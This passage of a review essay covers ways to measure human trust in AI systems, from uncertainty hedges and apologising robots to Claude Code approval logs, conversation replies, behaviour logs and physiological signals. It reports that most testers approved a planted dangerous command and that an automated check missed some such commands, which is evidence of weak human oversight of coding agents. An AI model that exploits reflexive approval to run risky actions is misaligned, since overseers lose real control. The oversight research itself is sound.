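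The system in the fourth row is closer to what a company could build. Its hedges had the same wording but appeared whenever the model's own uncertainty was high. About 69 per cent of the hedged moves were wrong, only slightly above the 64 per cent error rate for all moves. People accepted fewer right moves and fewer wrong ones, and by this calculation responded correctly no more often than people who saw only the description. When the model hedged on a right move, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

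The model's uncertainty was a poor guide because it did not reveal a common kind of mistake. When the researchers put similar-looking pieces on the board, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 per cent, but the model's reported uncertainty barely changed. It often chose a lookalike with about as much confidence as it chose the right piece. A language model that reads loan files could similarly confuse two applicants who share a surname and report the wrong person's income without expressing doubt. A note of whose payslip the figure came from would help the loan officer more than an uncertainty estimate.

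## Evidence from people using systems over time

In most experiments, people use a system for a single session, but a loan officer may work with the same model for years. During that time, her trust in it can grow, collapse after a bad loan and partly recover.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured trust repeatedly while 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched bricks in one task and counted them in another. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, which restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. For example, with a 44 per cent recovery, trust that had fallen from 80 to 50 out of 100 would return to about 63. A researcher who measured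 trust only at the end would record moderate trust and miss the effects of both the failure and the apology.

After the apology, answers to the trust scale's questions about interaction and communication recovered most, while answers about competence recovered only partly. An apology does not make a robot better at counting bricks, so much of the recovered trust was probably unwarranted.

These participants were still following a script in a laboratory. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scenarios limit what researchers can learn about how people gain, lose and regain trust in natural settings. Records of ordinary use can cover months and many thousands of people. But the companies that keep them rarely know what each user stood to lose or whether the system's output was right, and an evaluator needs both facts to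 judge trust.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running commands or editing files. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval, and users could interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic compared accounts with different numbers of completed sessions.

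| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions with full automatic approval** | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| **Stretches of work that the user interrupted** | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but other explanations also fit, including several that the company raises. Because manual approval was the default, some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting.

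Selection could produce the same rise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 stay for 750 sessions but only 20 of the 80 do, the rate rises from 20 per cent to 43 per cent (15 of 35). The study's figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. Anthropic could test this by following the same people over time.

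The work also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent over that period, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27 per cent. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for people who knew the subject well and about five for novices. People whose prompts each set off 12 actions have more reason to stop approving them one by one, regardless of how much they trust the agent.

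The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, also doubled among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This pattern would be consistent with warranted trust, but a better agent also needs less correction from users whose trust has not changed.

Anthropic attributes experienced users' more frequent interruptions to a different style of supervision. People who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, whereas those who use automatic approval step in when something goes wrong. Harder tasks may also need more human input. The increase therefore may not mean that experienced users trust the agent less. Some interruptions have little to do with doubt. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 7 per cent the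 user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Trust is therefore one of several possible causes of both trends. Users had real work at stake, but the records do not show how much. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of individual actions from 1 to 10 for agents that its customers build themselves. Even with these ratings, it could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or part of a test.

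### Whether approval shows trust or habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a product announcement from August 2026, reported that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users trust the agent, approve requests out of habit, or check each one carefully. If three commands in 100 were dangerous, someone who read every command and refused only those three would also approve 97 per cent.

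Other figures in the announcement make habit more plausible. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they do not simply accept whatever it proposes. But a rejected plan may need only a small change, and a plan is more interesting to read than one more routine command. The 97 per cent also leaves out users who no longer see the requests, as a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

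Anthropic also commissioned a test with a known right answer. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

This is good evidence that many testers were not reading the requests, but it does not fully separate habit from trust. Someone who has seen 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect another, and may stop reading because of that expectation. To tell the two apart, the vendor would have had to ask testers what they expected. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment instead of on their own code. The risk was real in the February records, but quality was not known there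 as it was in the test.

Anthropic has a stake in how people read these figures. The August announcement argued for a new default, in which an automated check replaces most requests for permission, and reported that this check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The February study advised against rules that would require people to approve every action. The study described experienced users as active supervisors, whereas the announcement described approval as largely reflexive. Each description may be true of different users, but both support asking for permission less often, and outsiders cannot examine the underlying records. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and prefers the automated check to constant approvals, but notes that it still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

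### What people say next in a conversation

Chatbot users have no approve button, but their next message may show whether they accepted an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's reply, taken from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to have collected. A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 of them the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and these fell into three groups:

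- checking, such as asking for a source
- challenging, such as saying that the answer is wrong
- accepting, which means carrying on without visibly doing either

Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the time, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the most sceptical tenth had rates of about 71 per cent or more. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing.

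The order of replies helps show whether trust stays broken after a bad answer. Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so again than users who had just accepted one. Most of this gap came from differences between conversations. Within the same conversation it nearly vanished, and it was only 3.9 points in conversations with ten or more relevant replies. Some people or subjects seem to attract scrutiny throughout, so the overall gap is weak evidence of lasting damage to trust.

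Answers rarely gave users much to check. Only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. About 32 per cent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, though the method for detecting such appeals was imprecise. Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer when it expressed uncertainty.

None of these replies is a reliable measure of trust. A user who silently looks up the answer elsewhere counts as accepting it, and one who gives up on the chatbot and never replies does not appear in the data. Someone who asks for a source may trust the answer and want to read more. Biswas and Lin did not score the answers for accuracy, so a 28.7 per cent rate of scrutiny could be more or less than the answers warranted. The language model's labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89 per cent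 of the checking labels and 92 per cent of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

### Mouse movements and copying

A record of how someone works can reveal checking that never appears in their messages. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people recruited from two universities. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with help from a language model that the researchers had instructed to give plausible wrong information. The researchers measured over-reliance in the article and trip tasks as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final work, and in the ranking task as how much worse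 people did with the model than without it.

The researchers cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar windows, and looked for groups in which over-reliance was unusually high or low. They found five patterns.

| Behaviour | More over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying (trip)** | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, without editing | One to three, often with edits |
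| **Starting work (article and trip)** | No matching pattern | Reading the task closely before using the model |
| **Consulting the model (ranking)** | Returning to its answer for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking alone |
| **Editing (article)** | Rapid scrolling and pasting of long passages | Small changes at precise places |
| **Hesitating (ranking)** | A long pause, a question to the model, then acceptance | No matching pattern |

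The last pattern shows that not every question is scrutiny. One participant told the model why they disagreed, "and it convinced me", but they ended up with the wrong answer. In a conversation log, that exchange would probably count as a challenge.

Because the errors were planted, the system's quality is known, unlike in most usage logs. However, the risk was low, and the 15-minute limits may have made people hurry for reasons unrelated to trust. Several patterns also come from only a few people, and the hesitation pattern comes from nine. Each window is assigned its participant's single score for the whole task, so one person can contribute many windows to the same pattern. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. If a bank flagged every officer who pasted a long passage, it would also flag officers who had already checked the passage.

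### Estimating trust while people work

Some researchers want a system to estimate a user's trust as it changes and respond when that trust is too high or too low. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to do this. At each step, the chatbot scores the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness between 0 and 1 and compares the two scores.

After each chatbot answer, the participant fills in a questionnaire, accepting or rejecting the answer and giving four ratings, including how reliable it seems. The chatbot combines these responses into a trust estimate using subjective logic, which keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty separate. The decision to accept or reject has a weight of 0.845, and the ratings have a weight of 0.155.

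The trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test. A hidden observer sometimes adds a fault to the chatbot's answer, or makes the chatbot correct or explain something, and records how good or bad this is for trustworthiness. The chatbot updates the estimate with Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines conflicting evidence and leaves some belief uncommitted. Half of the uncommitted belief counts towards trustworthiness, so the initial 0.925 is 0.85 belief plus half of the 0.15 that is uncommitted.

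The chatbot then subtracts trustworthiness from trust. In legal tasks, a difference above 0.06 means over-trust and one below −0.06 means under-trust. Either can trigger a warning to the user and a new instruction to the language model. The table shows data over time for one participant without legal training.

| Step | Event | Trust | Trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Start | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
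| **3** | First fault | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| **4** | Participant's ratings rise | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| **5** | Second fault | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| **6** | Participant reacts | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| **8** | Correction | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
| **9** | Participant notices an inconsistency | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| **10** | After an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

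The largest gap, at step 5, arises because the chatbot lowers its trustworthiness estimate before the participant has seen the faulty answer, but updates the trust estimate only after the participant has rated it. The under-trust at step 1 is also an artifact of the measurement. All 15 participants began in under-trust because a benchmark score of 0.925 was higher than any questionnaire score, even though on average they said they were inclined to trust the chatbot.

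Across 144 steps, the observer introduced 25 faults, and the trust estimate did not change after 16 of them. Participants may have missed these faults or thought them unimportant. Corrections narrowed the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, but did so by raising the trustworthiness estimate. In three of the six, the participant's estimated trust rose too, so the chatbot could report an improvement while the person became less cautious.

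A more serious problem is that the two numbers measure different things on the same scale. One is based mostly on whether people accept answers, which is reliance, and the other on an observer's judgement of events. There is no evidence that a 0.7 on the first is equivalent to a 0.7 on the second. Participants could also see both numbers as they worked, which may have influenced their ratings. Ding and colleagues present the results as findings about their design, not about users. They recommend replacing the observer with automatic evidence and starting from performance on the task at hand.

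### Signals from the eyes, skin, heart and brain

Asking people for four ratings after every answer interrupts them, which is one reason researchers have turned to physiological measures. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, notes that these measures can track trust in real time and disrupt work less than questionnaires do.

Gaze has the clearest link to behaviour. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by De Visser and others in which people spent more time watching an automated parking system when they reported trusting it less. But a loan officer may also look longer at a prediction because it is interesting or badly laid out.

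Skin signals are harder to interpret. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, another review, reports that lower skin conductance, which depends on sweat, goes with higher trust. Lower conductance also suggests less mental effort and emotional arousal, so a bored officer could produce the same reading as a trusting one. In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), models used skin signals and images of people's faces to predict trust decisions. They predicted better with data from six to three seconds before a decision than with data from the last three seconds. The body may therefore respond early, but predicting a decision from that response does not show that the response reflects trust.

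Heart rate has worked less well as a measure of trust. Stites and colleagues cite an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures, behaviour and ratings showed little agreement. Heart rate changes more slowly than gaze, and it also reflects stress and workload.

Brain recordings give mixed results. Stites and colleagues recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes while they watched a simulated algorithm do a simple letter task. The researchers had set the algorithm to be right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. One late brain response was larger when the more reliable version made a mistake, as one would expect if its mistakes were more surprising. Two earlier responses did not differ with reliability. The researchers state that no brain response is specific to trust in automation. Their participants also had little to lose, because they only watched and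 made no decisions. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) links brain activity and pupil size to a music recommender's accuracy and to the gap between the reward people expected and the one they got. Surprise at a bad song is related to trust, but people can also be surprised by a system they distrust.

Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, come closer to meeting the conditions for evaluating trust. Participants monitored simulated satellite systems on four separate days. The less reliable systems were right about two thirds of the time, and the others much more often. Participants' pay depended on how many of the systems' decisions they reviewed and how accurately. Every 30 seconds, they rated their trust with a slider, using a definition close to Lee and See's.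 The researchers trained a model to estimate these ratings from brain activity. Its estimates followed the ratings more closely than those of two simpler models did.

Researchers use the slider ratings to interpret the brain signal, so errors in the ratings limit what the signal can prove. If officers overstate their trust because a manager is watching, a model trained to reproduce their ratings will learn to overstate it too. Such a model could still estimate trust between ratings without interrupting anyone. Researchers would need to check it again in each new setting, because they know little about whether brain signals linked to trust carry over from one technology to another (Hopko and Mehta, 2021, *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*).

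### A usage log for the loan model

The bank can learn more from ordinary records if it plans in advance how to collect them. Suppose that in tests on past loans, a new version of the model is right for 90 per cent of self-employed applicants, up from 80 per cent. The bank installs it at the northern branch in July and the southern branch in October, and tells each branch the test results at installation. It logs officers' decisions on self-employed applicants and whether the officers opened the full file before deciding.

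| | North, spring | North, summer | South, spring | South, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the model** | 70% | 82% | 70% | 71% |
| **Opened the file, small loans** | 40% | 22% | 40% | 39% |
| **Opened the file, large loans** | 85% | 84% | 85% | 85% |

Some of the rise in agreement may not come from trust. An officer who ignores the model and is right 70 per cent of the time would agree with the old version on 62 per cent of applicants and with the new one on 66 per cent, because a better model matches her right answers more often. Opening the file is a more direct sign of checking than agreement is. Northern officers checked less once the model improved, but only on small loans, where a mistake costs little.

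That pattern is consistent with reliance that follows both the model's quality and the risk. The northern branch may also have been short of staff in July, so the bank should compare workloads and ask officers at both branches, before and after the change, how much they trust the model on self-employed applicants.
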